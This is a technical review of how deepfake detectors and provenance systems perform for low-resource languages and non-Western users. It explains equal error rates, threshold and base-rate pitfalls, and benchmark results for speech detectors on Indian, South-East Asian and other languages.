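# How well deepfake detection and content provenance work for low-resource languages and non-Western populations

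## What do deepfake detectors and provenance systems do, and when do they protect someone?

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has generated or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A deepfake detector scores a file for signs of AI generation or alteration and compares the score with a threshold. A provenance system records where a file came from and how people edited it, so that later viewers can check its history.

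People need such tools because they are bad at spotting deepfakes themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites a study in which listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time.

But developers have built and tested the tools on a fairly narrow range of people. Most public collections of synthetic speech are in English or Chinese (Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta, 2025, *IndicSynth*). Forensic experts cited in *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), written for the human rights organisation WITNESS, say that popular collections of face videos consist largely of white faces. Researchers have to measure whether the tools also work for a Hausa speaker, a dark-skinned face or a clip that has passed through WhatsApp several times. Interpreting those measurements takes some knowledge of what a detector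 computes.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

To build a detector, developers collect a set of real files and a set of fake ones, often making the fakes themselves with known generators. Training software then adjusts a neural network, example by example, until it scores the two sets differently. Nobody specifies which clues the network should use, so it may learn to detect traces of synthesis, such as odd frequency patterns, or incidental differences between the sets, such as how the files were saved. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a basic problem of the field in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from the Chinese company Tencent.

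A detector gives each file a score. Suppose it runs from 0 to 1 and a higher score means "more likely fake". Someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a file. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are real recordings that the detector calls fake. Raising it reduces false positives but produces more false negatives, which are fakes that the detector calls real. If the scores of real and fake files overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

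To compare detectors with a single figure, researchers adjust the threshold until the two error rates are equal and report that rate, called the equal error rate (EER). Lower is better, and 50% is no better than chance. At an EER of 10%, the detector misses one fake in ten and flags one real recording in ten.

The EER can make a detector look more reliable than it is in practice. Finding the balance point requires knowing which test files are fake, and nobody knows that about a clip that has just arrived on a phone. A working detector therefore uses a threshold that somebody set beforehand with other data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a widely used speech detector with an EER of 0.21% on its home benchmark, which is in English. They kept the threshold from that benchmark and ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a separate collection of 31,779 recordings.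 It let through only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the real speech. When the threshold was chosen afterwards, the EER on the same collection was a tolerable-looking 11.2%.

Both figures can be true because the EER measures how well the scores separate real from fake, not whether the threshold is in the right place. Here, the old threshold misclassified most of the real recordings from the new collection as fake. Zhou and Wang prove that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the EER unchanged, however much it changes the detector's decisions. They also tried seven automatic corrections that need no labelled data. The best one cut the average of the two error rates on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%, but on another collection, where 96% of the files were fake, it made the detector accept every file as real. A low EER therefore does not guarantee a usable tool,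 though they tested only one detector and the size of the problem will differ for others.

Detectors can become less accurate under domain shift, which is a difference between the data they were trained on and the data they are used on. The difference can be in the generator that made the fake, the subject matter, or what happened to the file before it reached the detector, and a detector may handle one kind of shift but not another. In a comparison of image detectors compiled by Jia and colleagues, the detector SAFE reached 88.4% accuracy on fakes from generators absent from its training, but 58.6% when the kind of image changed.

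Video detectors show a similar drop. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors scoring 99% on FaceForensics++, a standard laboratory dataset from 2019, fall to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. The real-world clips came from five social platforms and included the subtitles, stickers, scrolling comments and skin-smoothing filters that users add. Three of the five platforms (Xiaohongshu, BiliBili and Kuaishou) are Chinese, so even this much more realistic test covers little of what circulates in Lagos or Dhaka. Languages missing from the training data and skin tones that rarely appear in it are also domain shifts.

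### A thousand forwarded clips

How far someone can trust a detector's warning depends on both its error rates and the share of incoming clips that are fake. Suppose two detectors check the same 1,000 forwarded clips, of which 20 are fake and 980 are real. One misclassifies 10% of both the fake and the real clips, and the other misclassifies 40%.

| | 10% error both ways | 40% error both ways |
|---|---|---|
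| Fakes caught (of 20) | 18 | 12 |
| Fakes missed | 2 | 8 |
| Real clips wrongly flagged (of 980) | 98 | 392 |
| All flagged clips | 116 | 404 |
| Share of flagged clips that are fake | 15.5% | 3.0% |

The better detector catches nearly every fake, but more than five out of six of its warnings are wrong. The worse one is close to useless, because a warning raises the chance that a clip is fake only from 2% to 3%. Passing a clip also adds little evidence that it is real, since 8 of the 596 clips this detector passes are fakes.

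The rule behind the table is short. If p is the share of fakes among the incoming files, the share of flagged files that are fake equals

(p × true-positive rate) ÷ (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate),

where the true-positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector catches. Jia and colleagues give an example with a much stricter detector, one that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real files. With 1% of files fake, about 48% of its flags are right. In the thousand-clip case, a detector that catches 18 fakes could wrongly flag at most 18 real clips, under 2% of them, before its warnings became wrong more often than right.

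Accuracy, the figure vendors like to advertise, can hide all of this. A program that called every one of the thousand clips real would be right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the 10% detector, but it would catch no fakes. Accuracy can also mislead when most of the test items are fake. In the test set of *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the images are fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would be right 79% of the time. Three of the models in that comparison recognised almost no real images as real.

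Whether 2% is a realistic share depends heavily on where one looks. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake in a realistic mix. A late-2023 collection of over 2,000 heavily forwarded WhatsApp items from three Indian villages contained fewer than a dozen AI-made ones, or about half a percent. That share has probably risen since. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked Community Notes, the corrections that users of the platform X write under posts, and found that notes about AI-generated images and videos had climbed steadily since 2023, with those about video accelerating most in recent months. The share in a fact-checker's inbox is likely higher, because people send in what they already suspect. If half of that inbox were fake, 90% of the better detector's flags would be right. The same detector can therefore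 be useful to a newsroom but raise too many false alarms as a filter on everybody's messages.

Both error rates are also plausible. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test using deepfakes shared on social media that year, found no commercial system that reached 90% accuracy, according to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, a measure of how reliably a detector scores fakes above real files. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, is more hopeful about proprietary tools for images and video. It speculates that they could be about 95% accurate if the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. A 10% error rate is therefore roughly what a good detector achieves in fair conditions. The 68.2% accuracy on real-world video means an error rate of about 32%,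 most of the way to the rate in the worse column.

### Signed records, watermarks and fingerprints

A detector that finds nothing has not shown that a recording is genuine. The generator may simply be too new for it. This is an awkward gap for anyone who has filmed something true and hears it dismissed as AI, and it is where provenance has most to offer. Young and colleagues distinguish three methods:

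- Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file under a digital signature that breaks if anyone alters the record.
- A watermark is a signal hidden in the image or sound itself, which a matching decoder can read.
- Fingerprint matching computes a short code from the content of a file and looks for the same or a similar code in a database of known files.

Fingerprint databases, watermarks and signatures work best on files that somebody registered, marked or signed beforehand. A fingerprint database can recognise an abusive image only if that image is already in it. Malicious content from open-source generators will usually have no signature or watermark, but neither will a real video from a phone that does not sign its recordings. A missing mark is therefore not evidence that a file is real or fake, though viewers may well treat it as evidence. Young and colleagues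 worry that genuine recordings could lose credibility because they lack a provenance record. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the scene was true.

Even so, Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy defence against the claim that a real recording is fake. If they are right, people whose cameras and apps don't support signing have no good technical way to rebut that claim, however accurate detectors become.

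### Low-resource does not mean small

A low-resource language is one with little recorded speech or text available for training AI, however many people speak it. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed the definitions in published papers and found that they draw on four things: a language's financial and political history; its human and digital resources; the existing linguistic knowledge, data and technology; and how much say its speakers have in what gets built for them. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) argued that the label had become almost meaningless because papers had applied it to Japanese, Arabic and even Chinese. That criticism of the term in general is fair, but the narrow definition is still useful for detection, because the examples used to train a detector limit what it can cover.

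A language can have many speakers and still be low-resourced. Sharma and colleagues class Hindi (about 611 million speakers, counting second-language speakers), Bengali (274 million), Marathi (99 million) and Telugu (96 million) as low-resourced. Catalan has roughly 10 million speakers, but the Catalan part of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), a public collection of volunteers reading aloud, has 3,891 hours from almost 37,000 people. The Hindi part of the same release is a 544-megabyte download on the Mozilla Data Collective site, barely larger than the one for Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. The Catalan download was 77.9 gigabytes in the previous release, over 140 times the size of the Hindi one.

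Recorded Hindi also exists outside Common Voice. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used a public set of real speech in 12 Indian languages. But a speech detector needs labelled fakes as well as real voices, and the labelled fakes are mostly in English and Chinese.

The shortage is also not permanent. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) uses the term "low-resourced" because it describes a language's state at a given moment, which can change. For example, Pashto has more than 60 million speakers, and its data in Common Voice grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in December 2025 (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026, *From Scarcity to Scale*).

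"Non-Western" is a much rougher category. It includes Mandarin speakers in China, who have large detection datasets in their own language and a law that requires labels on AI-generated content. Hindi speakers in India have far less data to draw on, despite the country's large technology industry. Someone in Sudan may have little data and a poor connection, and be living through a war. For dark-skinned people in London or Atlanta, the language problem mostly disappears, but any problem with faces remains. Language, appearance, phones and apps, and how well institutions work all vary separately, so a detector's results on Tamil speech don't show how well it handles a Ghanaian face.

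### Four conditions for protection

Whether a safeguard protects a particular person comes down to four conditions, and it needs all of them:

1. It works on the person's language and face.
2. It works on the file as it reaches them.
3. Someone they can turn to has access to it.
4. Its result leads to action in time.

The conditions draw on the experience of WITNESS, whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has connected fact-checkers and journalists with forensic experts since 2023. Based on the cases it handled, anlen and Wojciak wrote a longer checklist for makers of detection tools and described a "detection equity gap" between what the tools can do and what they deliver where people most need them. People escalated these cases because they found them hard, so the cases can show how tools fail but not how often.

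In one Sudanese case, experts struggled to verify a recorded conversation because their tool could not process the language spoken. Darker skin and heavy compression together hindered detection in a video of a Ghanaian politician, so that case failed both of the first two conditions. The second condition can also fail alone. A clip that purported to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was of such poor quality that detection tools were ineffective, however well they might have worked on the original file.

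Access depends partly on money and skill. anlen and Wojciak mention paywalls, unstable internet connections and a voice tool that required its users to program in Python. The quality of the available tools also matters. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several free detectors and received conflicting answers; one detector marked the original as manipulated. The response force, which had better tools, reached a firm result. In Myanmar, online detectors wrongly flagged a real video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon, as fake. Giving everyone an unreliable detector may be worse than giving them none, for the reason shown in the thousand-clip table.

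Technical papers mostly leave out the last condition, which is that somebody has to act on a correct result. That person has to understand the result and be able to defend it. Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they found confidence scores hard to interpret. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, the experts concluded that it was authentic but had trouble producing evidence that would persuade anyone else. Some victims are harmed even when everyone knows that AI made the content, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes about sexual images of children. Protecting those children depends on how fast someone takes the images down.

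## How well do voice detectors trained on English work in other languages?

Researchers have run publicly available voice detectors on speech in more than 60 languages. Error rates are often very high, and they vary between languages in ways that are hard to predict. It is harder to tell whether language causes the errors, because a test in a new language nearly always changes something else, such as the microphones, the speakers or the software that made the fakes.

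### Twelve Indian languages

Sharma and colleagues' IndicSynth dataset contains about 4,000 hours of synthetic speech in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The fakes are based on the voices of 989 real people. Most of the fakes come from two generators: XTTS-v2, which turns text into speech in a voice copied from a recording, and FreeVC24, which converts one person's recorded speech into another person's voice. A third generator, VITS, supplied extra Bengali clips.

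Sharma and colleagues drew 25 test sets, one for each pairing of language and generator. Each had 16,000 clips, half real and half fake, with men and women equally represented. They ran three public detectors on each set without further training: AASIST, a smaller version called AASIST-L, and RawNet2. All three had been trained on the same English benchmark, ASVspoof 2019. On that benchmark's test files, AASIST has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% and AASIST-L 0.99%. RawNet2 was already weaker in English, with an EER of 22.38% on a later benchmark.

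On Indian speech, AASIST's EER ran from 33.4% to 93.2%. Here are the results for four of the languages.

| Language | Generator | AASIST | AASIST-L | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | XTTS-v2 | 70.1% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Bengali | FreeVC24 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 53.5% |
| Bengali | VITS | 93.2% | 89.4% | 48.3% |
| Hindi | XTTS-v2 | 42.0% | 45.4% | 14.5% |
| Hindi | FreeVC24 | 81.8% | 81.9% | 48.5% |
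| Sanskrit | XTTS-v2 | 33.4% | 38.8% | 7.95% |
| Sanskrit | FreeVC24 | 84.2% | 86.6% | 58.4% |
| Tamil | XTTS-v2 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 51.7% |
| Tamil | FreeVC24 | 81.7% | 83.1% | 55.0% |

AASIST did worse than chance on 23 of the 25 sets. RawNet2 stayed between 42% and 58% on 23 sets, which is close to guessing, but it did far better on XTTS-v2 clips in Sanskrit and Hindi. Its worst result was also in Sanskrit, on clips from a different generator, FreeVC24.

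The way Sharma and colleagues made the fakes may explain the two exceptions. For ten of the languages, they trained XTTS-v2 further on real recordings in that language so that its output would sound more like the target speakers. For Hindi and Sanskrit, they used the generator as released, and all three detectors had their lowest EERs on XTTS-v2 clips in those two languages. The extra training may have removed traces that the detectors would otherwise have picked up, but this can't be checked in the dataset because no language has clips from both versions of the generator.

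AASIST did much worse on FreeVC24 clips than on XTTS-v2 clips in all 12 languages, with EERs averaging about 81% and 57% respectively. No native speakers rated the fakes, so how convincing they sound to people is unknown. A language-identification program recognised only 9% of the Sanskrit fakes as Sanskrit, compared with 41% of the real recordings.

### How an error rate can exceed 50%

At the threshold where AASIST's two error rates are equal, it labels 93.2% of the real Bengali clips as fake and 93.2% of the VITS fakes as real. Guessing would give an equal error rate (EER) of 50%.

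This means AASIST ranks the clips backwards. For a random pair of one real Bengali clip and one VITS fake, the chance that the real clip falls on the "fake" side of the threshold and the fake on the "real" side is 0.932 × 0.932, or about 87%. AASIST therefore scores the fake as more real than the genuine recording in at least about 87% of such pairs.

Reversing all of AASIST's classifications would give an EER of 6.8%, which is fairly good. AASIST must therefore be detecting a strong and consistent difference between the real and fake clips, but assigning the labels the wrong way round. A detector that simply couldn't distinguish real from fake clips in an unfamiliar language would have an EER of about 50%, as RawNet2 mostly did.

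Reversing the verdicts isn't a practical fix. It would help with Bengali VITS clips but raise the EER on Sanskrit XTTS-v2 clips from 33% to 67%, and someone checking a forwarded voice note doesn't know which generator, if any, made it.

### Phones and studios

The backward ranking suggests that something about the real recordings misleads the detector. A likely cause is that AASIST learned what real voices sound like from about the cleanest recordings available. The real speech in its training data, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), comes from VCTK, an English collection recorded in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, also describe the speech in earlier editions of the benchmark as studio-quality.

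The real speech in IndicSynth's tests came from *IndicSUPERB* (Javed, Bhogale and colleagues, 2022), for which 1,218 people across 203 Indian districts read sentences aloud into an Android app. The work began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when participants couldn't easily gather. Checkers rejected any clip with background noise, and in the early phase they discarded nearly 60% of the recordings, mostly for noise or misread text. The organisers then asked people to record at night, when traffic and household chatter were lowest.

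So the Indian recordings were quiet, but they were not studio recordings. If AASIST treats studio-like sound as a sign of authenticity, it would rate speech from a phone in an ordinary room as more likely to be fake and a generator's clean output as more likely to be real. That would produce the backward ranking that Sharma and colleagues found, but this explanation is an inference that they did not test.

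Some evidence supports it. Detectors can also rate real speech as more likely to be fake than actual fakes when the language stays the same. In *XMAD-Bench*, Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors separately in each of seven languages, using Common Voice recordings and fakes based on them. They then tested each detector in its training language, but with real speech from a different source and fakes from different generators. In English, where the new real speech came from audiobooks, two of the six detectors had EERs above 50%. In Arabic, where it came from YouTube, three did, and the worst reached 68.5%. Most of these detectors had made almost no errors on test clips from the original sources. Similarly, the detector that Zhou and Wang tested rejected most of the real speech in a collection of mainly English clips.

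Other evidence fits the studio explanation less well. Ciobanu and colleagues also added artificial hiss to Romanian test clips. The EER of one of their better detectors rose only from 2.2% to 4.6%, and to 5.9% when the hiss made some words hard to make out, though echo and cheap microphones may raise it more. The Hindi and Sanskrit exceptions also fit the explanation poorly. The released version of XTTS-v2 had no extra training on the phone recordings, so its output should have sounded least like them and fooled AASIST most, but it fooled AASIST least.

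Recording conditions probably cause some of the errors, but are unlikely to cause all of them. A cleaner test would record the same people reading English and Hindi sentences on the same phones, then clone both sets of recordings in the same way. IndicSynth has no English control of this kind.

### Sixty-six languages and no real speech

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, tested many more languages, but only with fakes. Their dataset, LRLspoof, contains 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages from 24 open-source generators. They deliberately left out real speech because recordings from another dataset would differ from the fakes in many incidental ways, and a detector might separate the two by those differences alone.

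Computing an EER requires real clips, so Borodin and colleagues set the thresholds using other data. They pooled the clips from six existing benchmarks and, for each of 11 public detectors, took the threshold at the EER. They then applied that threshold unchanged to all 66 languages and measured the share of fakes that each detector caught, called the spoof rejection rate.

The share of Hindi fakes caught ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the detector. Two detectors caught essentially none, seven caught fewer than 8%, and three caught more than 93%. The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal to Hindi speakers, and they could not identify a good one from English benchmark results.

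The differences between languages are just as large for a single detector. In LRLspoof, one generator, Indic-TTS, made all the fakes in the Indian languages Odia, Gujarati, Assamese and Manipuri. These are the shares of those fakes that five of the detectors caught.

| Detector | Odia | Gujarati | Assamese | Manipuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res2tcn | 71.1% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| nes2net | 40.9% | 6.5% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
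| df_arena_500 | 81.8% | 17.7% | 94.5% | 54.9% |
| ssl_aasist | 68.1% | 91.1% | 37.2% | 90.2% |
| w2v2_1b | 38.1% | 55.4% | 0.0% | 59.2% |

Assamese was the easiest of the four languages for two of these detectors and the hardest for the other three. Gujarati was the easiest for ssl_aasist and the hardest for nes2net and df_arena_500. The order of difficulty varies by detector, so it makes little sense to call any of these languages hard to protect in general.

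Borodin and colleagues made similar comparisons for other language pairs. With Indic-TTS generating the fakes in both languages, res2tcn's detection rate was 59 percentage points higher in Odia than in Hindi, and the rate for another detector, rescapsguard, was 75 points higher. With the Piper generator, aasist3 caught almost every Danish fake but only 0.2% of the Welsh ones. Some of the gaps they list differ by more than ten points from those implied by their own rates for each language, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, but the largest gaps are far too big for these discrepancies to matter.

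They conclude that language can be an independent source of error. But when they compared languages on the same generator, they used its default settings for each language, including the default voice, so switching from Danish to Welsh probably also changed the speaker. The detector may have been reacting to that speaker or to the recordings used to create the voice.

LRLspoof lists Australian English separately, which allows a comparison within one language. The detector df_arena_500 caught 40% of the fakes in the main English set, which came from four generators, and 98% of those in the Australian set, which came from one. For rescapsguard, the figures were 13% and 69%. Accent might explain part of the gap, but generators and voices can evidently shift a detector's catch rate by more than 50 points even when the language is the same.

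### Do low-resource languages fare worse?

In Borodin and colleagues' tests, ten of the 11 detectors caught a slightly larger share of the fakes in low-resource languages, on average, than across all 66 languages. The differences were between 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points. The exception, rescapsguard, caught half a point less. These averages contradict the paper's statement that several detectors degrade noticeably on low-resource languages. The paper counts a language as low-resource if it had less than 100 hours of read speech in a recent release of Common Voice, and 45 of the 66 languages meet that definition.

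The overall average understates the difference because it includes the low-resource languages. Based on the two averages, those ten detectors caught 8 to 17 percentage points more of the fakes in the low-resource languages than in the other 21 languages. Seven of the 11 detectors caught fewer than 14% of the English fakes, and nine did worse on English than on the low-resource languages on average.

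This doesn't mean that speakers of Chuvash or Odia are better protected than speakers of English. For one thing, the fakes differ between languages. The 24 generators range from old non-neural programs to recent voice-cloning systems, and many of the smaller languages have fakes from only one of them. If the generators available for small languages are cruder on average, their fakes will be easier to catch, but that advantage would disappear as better generators became available in those languages.

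A high catch rate can also hide a high rate of false positives. LRLspoof contains no real speech, so a program that called every clip fake would catch 100% of the fakes with no false positives. The detector with the best average, aasist3, caught 93% of the fakes in low-resource languages. Its pooled EER was about 41% on the six benchmarks used to set its threshold, so it wrongly flagged about 41% of the real clips there. The detector with the second-best average, w2v2_300, had a pooled EER of 33%. Both may simply call most unfamiliar audio fake.

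If aasist3 kept the same 41% false-positive rate on real speech in a low-resource language, it would wrongly flag about 400 of the 980 real recordings in the thousand-clip example. The true number could be lower or higher, and the LRLspoof data can't show which.

Low-resource status may also be a poor predictor of a detector's errors for a more basic reason. The label describes how much speech a language has in Common Voice, but an English-trained detector has learned from no other language, large or small. *HISPASpoof* (2025) lists six popular speech collections, and none of them includes Spanish, which has more than 600 million speakers. In LRLspoof, nes2net caught 0% of the Spanish fakes and 99.8% of the Chechen ones.

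### Does language itself cause the errors?

In *Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Kukanov and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the effect of language directly. They trained seven detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on WaveFake, a collection of English and Japanese fakes. Adding the Japanese clips to the English ones raised the EER of all seven detectors by between 4 and 9 percentage points, an average relative increase of about 20%.

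The change of dataset hurt accuracy far more than the change of language. AASIST's error rate rose from 0.83% on its original benchmark to 46.2% on the English part of WaveFake, and to 53.4% when the test also included Japanese clips.

Even the smaller rise may not be entirely due to language. The Japanese real speech comes from a different collection, and the mixed test included one additional version of a generator. A combined EER also uses one threshold for both languages. If Japanese clips, both real and fake, score higher or lower than English ones, the combined EER can rise even though the detector separates real from fake equally well in each language. After further experiments, Liu and colleagues estimated that a language mismatch worsens performance by more than 15% in relative terms, but they stress that this estimate depends on the training data, the detector and the languages.

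In *Revealing Cross-Lingual Bias in Synthetic Speech Detection under Controlled Conditions*, Moreno, Lima and colleagues (2025) trained a detector only on English and tested it on fakes in ten languages, all made by one generator with uniform settings. They also found that detection differed significantly by language. This is good evidence that such gaps can occur even when the generator stays the same. But the generator may produce better speech in some languages than in others, and uniform settings don't correct for that.

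Other results suggest that language matters much less once a detector has learned from varied enough audio. Liu and colleagues made a test set of voice-converted speech in Catalan, Hausa, Indonesian, Malay and Tamil. A detector trained on public English data had an EER of 33.5% on it. They then added about 480,000 private clips, 99.93% of them in English, to the training data, and the EER fell to 5.7%. On a second set, with fakes in Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian, it fell from 21.1% to 1.2%.

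Much of what had looked like a language problem went away with more varied English training clips. The extra clips were mostly real recordings, plus fakes from more than 70 generators. The improvement could have come from the variety of the recordings or of the generators, and some of the private fakes may have come from generators similar to those in the test. The detector is unlikely to have learned Hausa from the extra clips, since at most a few hundred of them were not in English.

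Ciobanu and colleagues found something similar when they trained detectors on Arabic, German, Romanian, Russian and Spanish and tested them on English and Mandarin. When the real recordings came from the same source as in training, the new languages barely affected the accuracy of five of the six detectors, which had EERs below 1.4%. When the sources and generators also changed, the same five had EERs between 12% and 18%. The detectors may have learned some quirk of the Common Voice recordings that works in any language, in which case we can learn little about speech itself from the low EERs.

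Li, Chen and Wei (2024), in *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, go further and argue that the realism of the fakes matters more than the language. They found that detectors built on large speech models and tuned only on English held up well on MLAAD, a collection of fakes in 38 languages. Because MLAAD contains no real speech, this test could measure how often the detectors missed fakes in those languages, but not how often they mistook real speech for fake. Many of the large models had also been trained on other languages before they were tuned as detectors. Whisper, for example, was trained on 680,000 hours of speech in 96 languages.

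More recent tests in Asia are less encouraging for English-trained detectors. *SEA-Spoof* (2025) covers Hindi, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, with fakes from ten open-source generators and four commercial ones. MoLEx, a recent detector built on a large speech model, had an EER of 1.25% on an English benchmark and 43.8% on SEA-Spoof. On the commercial fakes alone, it did worse than chance in five of the six languages, with EERs of 64.5% for Hindi and 68.6% for Tamil, compared with 48.5% for Vietnamese, the easiest. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) studied fakes made with neural codecs, which compress speech into a string of codes and rebuild it. Leading detectors trained on English were 94.1% accurate on English and 70.7% accurate on South-East Asian speech.

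These failures matter to anyone who has to rely on such a tool, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of language. The English benchmark resembled MoLEx's training data in ways that the Asian recordings did not. The generator also mattered at least as much as the language. With the same real recordings, MoLEx's EER was 35.8% on open-source fakes and 61.4% on commercial ones. AASIST3, another detector in the comparison, did equally poorly on the English and the Asian speech, with an EER of 34% on both.

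The figures in *SEA-Spoof* give little support to its suggestion that features such as tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words, may help explain which languages are harder for detectors. Thai and Vietnamese are both tonal and Hindi is not, but MoLEx's EER on commercial fakes was about the same for Thai (63.6%) as for Hindi, and 15 points lower for Vietnamese.

Language families don't predict the errors well either. Marek, Kawa and Syga (2025), in *Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?*, compared five English-trained detectors on eight European languages. They used real speech from audiobooks for every language and kept the generators as similar as they could. The best detector had an EER of 1.57% for English and did better in four languages it had not been trained to detect fakes in: Italian (0.31%), Polish (0.36%), French (0.38%) and Ukrainian (0.60%). Its EER for Russian, which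 is Slavic like Polish and Ukrainian, was 15.7%, though that figure varied greatly with the generators in the test.

The amount of each language in the underlying speech model's training data doesn't explain this. That model was trained on 166 hours of Russian, 72 hours of Ukrainian and more than 20,000 hours of Polish. The Ukrainian fakes came from different generators and were lower in quality, which probably made them easier to catch. The two weakest detectors had EERs above 42% even on English.

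Language probably has some effect of its own, but no study has cleanly separated it from the effects of voices, recording conditions and the quality of the fakes. Whatever the cause, a detector can have an EER below 1% in English and still tend to score fake Bengali clips as more genuine than real ones. Neither the size of a language nor its similarity to English reliably predicts this failure. Anyone who wants to use a detector in Bengali or Hausa needs test results on both real and fake speech in that language, recorded on the kinds of phones its speakers use.

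## Does training on local speech close the language gap?

Training a detector on speech in the languages it will be used on cuts its error rate, often to a few percent and sometimes below 1%. Researchers have tried this with 12 Indian languages, six languages spoken in South-East Asia, Urdu and Indian-accented English. But most of their test clips closely resemble the training clips, because the real voices come from the same recording projects and the fakes from the same software. The few tests on less similar clips gave worse results.

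### Codec fakes in twelve Indian languages

Many recent voice generators produce codes that a neural audio codec then converts into sound. This conversion leaves traces in the fakes, which are often called codec fakes.

Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, built a set of such fakes from the phone recordings that had served as real speech in the IndicSynth tests. They ran every recording through several codecs and labelled the rebuilt copies as fake. They then trained AASIST, the detector that had ranked Bengali clips backwards, either on this Indic data or on CodecFake, a similar dataset made from English studio recordings. They also developed their own detector, SATYAM, and ran the same tests on it. These are the equal error rates (EERs).

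| Trained on | Tested on | AASIST | SATYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| English | 12 Indian languages | 40.3% | 7.4% |
| 12 Indian languages | 12 Indian languages | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 12 Indian languages | English | 29.8% | 3.8% |
| Dravidian languages | Indo-European languages | 38.7% | 7.8% |
| Indo-European languages | Dravidian languages | 33.5% | 8.5% |

When trained on English, AASIST was 94.2% accurate on English speech but only 48.0% accurate on Indian speech. Training it on Indian speech lowered its equal error rate (EER) on Indian speech to 12.5%, close to the EER of the English-trained model on English.

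AASIST also fails when trained on Indian speech and tested on English, with an EER of 29.8%. Girish and colleagues attribute its earlier failure on Indian speech to the varied sounds and rhythms of Indian languages, but that can't fully explain why a detector trained on those languages does badly on English. The problem is the mismatch between training and test data, which differ here in recording conditions (studio versus phone) as well as language.

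The transfers within India are better evidence about the effect of language itself, because the same app collected all the real speech and the same codecs made the fakes. Four of the dataset's languages are Dravidian (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), and the other eight, including Hindi and Bengali, are Indo-European. When AASIST was trained on one family and tested on the other, its EER was between 33% and 39%. When Girish and colleagues instead split the 12 languages at random into two groups of six, its EER was 26.7% when trained on one group and tested on the other, and 31.1% when the groups were swapped. AASIST handled new codecs much better, with an EER of 14.4% on fakes from codecs absent from its training.

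AASIST performed much better with an unfamiliar codec than with an unfamiliar Indian language. This is some of the better evidence that language itself matters, but it doesn't fully isolate language's effect, because the transfer tests used less training data than the full experiment and the speakers changed along with the languages.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than the EERs. Each real recording has ten fake copies, one for every codec setting used in training. If the test set keeps that ratio, a detector that labelled every recording fake would be 91% accurate, slightly above AASIST's 90.6% after training on Indian speech.

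### What SATYAM combines

SATYAM starts with two existing speech models. Whisper, a multilingual speech recogniser, mainly captures what someone says, while TRILLsson captures how they say it, including emotion and vocal style. Each model turns a clip into a list of numbers, and small trainable layers convert both lists to the same size.

SATYAM then places the two lists in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits branching, tree-like relationships. During training, a penalty pulls the two descriptions of the speech towards each other, and a second penalty pulls the combined description towards a written instruction, "Analyze the speech for unnatural artifacts". If w stands for Whisper's description, t for TRILLsson's and p for the instruction, the combination is

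h = (w ⊕ t) ⊕ p,

where ⊕ is the hyperbolic version of addition. A language model, Qwen2-7B, receives h and answers "Real" or "Fake". Girish and colleagues left all three large models unchanged and trained only the connecting parts, about 3.75 million parameters.

They also tested the system with parts removed. The EER on Indian speech was 8.6% with Whisper alone and 8.1% with TRILLsson alone. Only joining the two gave 7.9%, pulling them together in ordinary flat space gave 5.4%, and the full hyperbolic system gave 3.3%. Without the instruction, the EER rose to 7.1%. This is curious because the instruction is identical for every clip and can't indicate which ones are fake. Any benefit must come from its effect on training.

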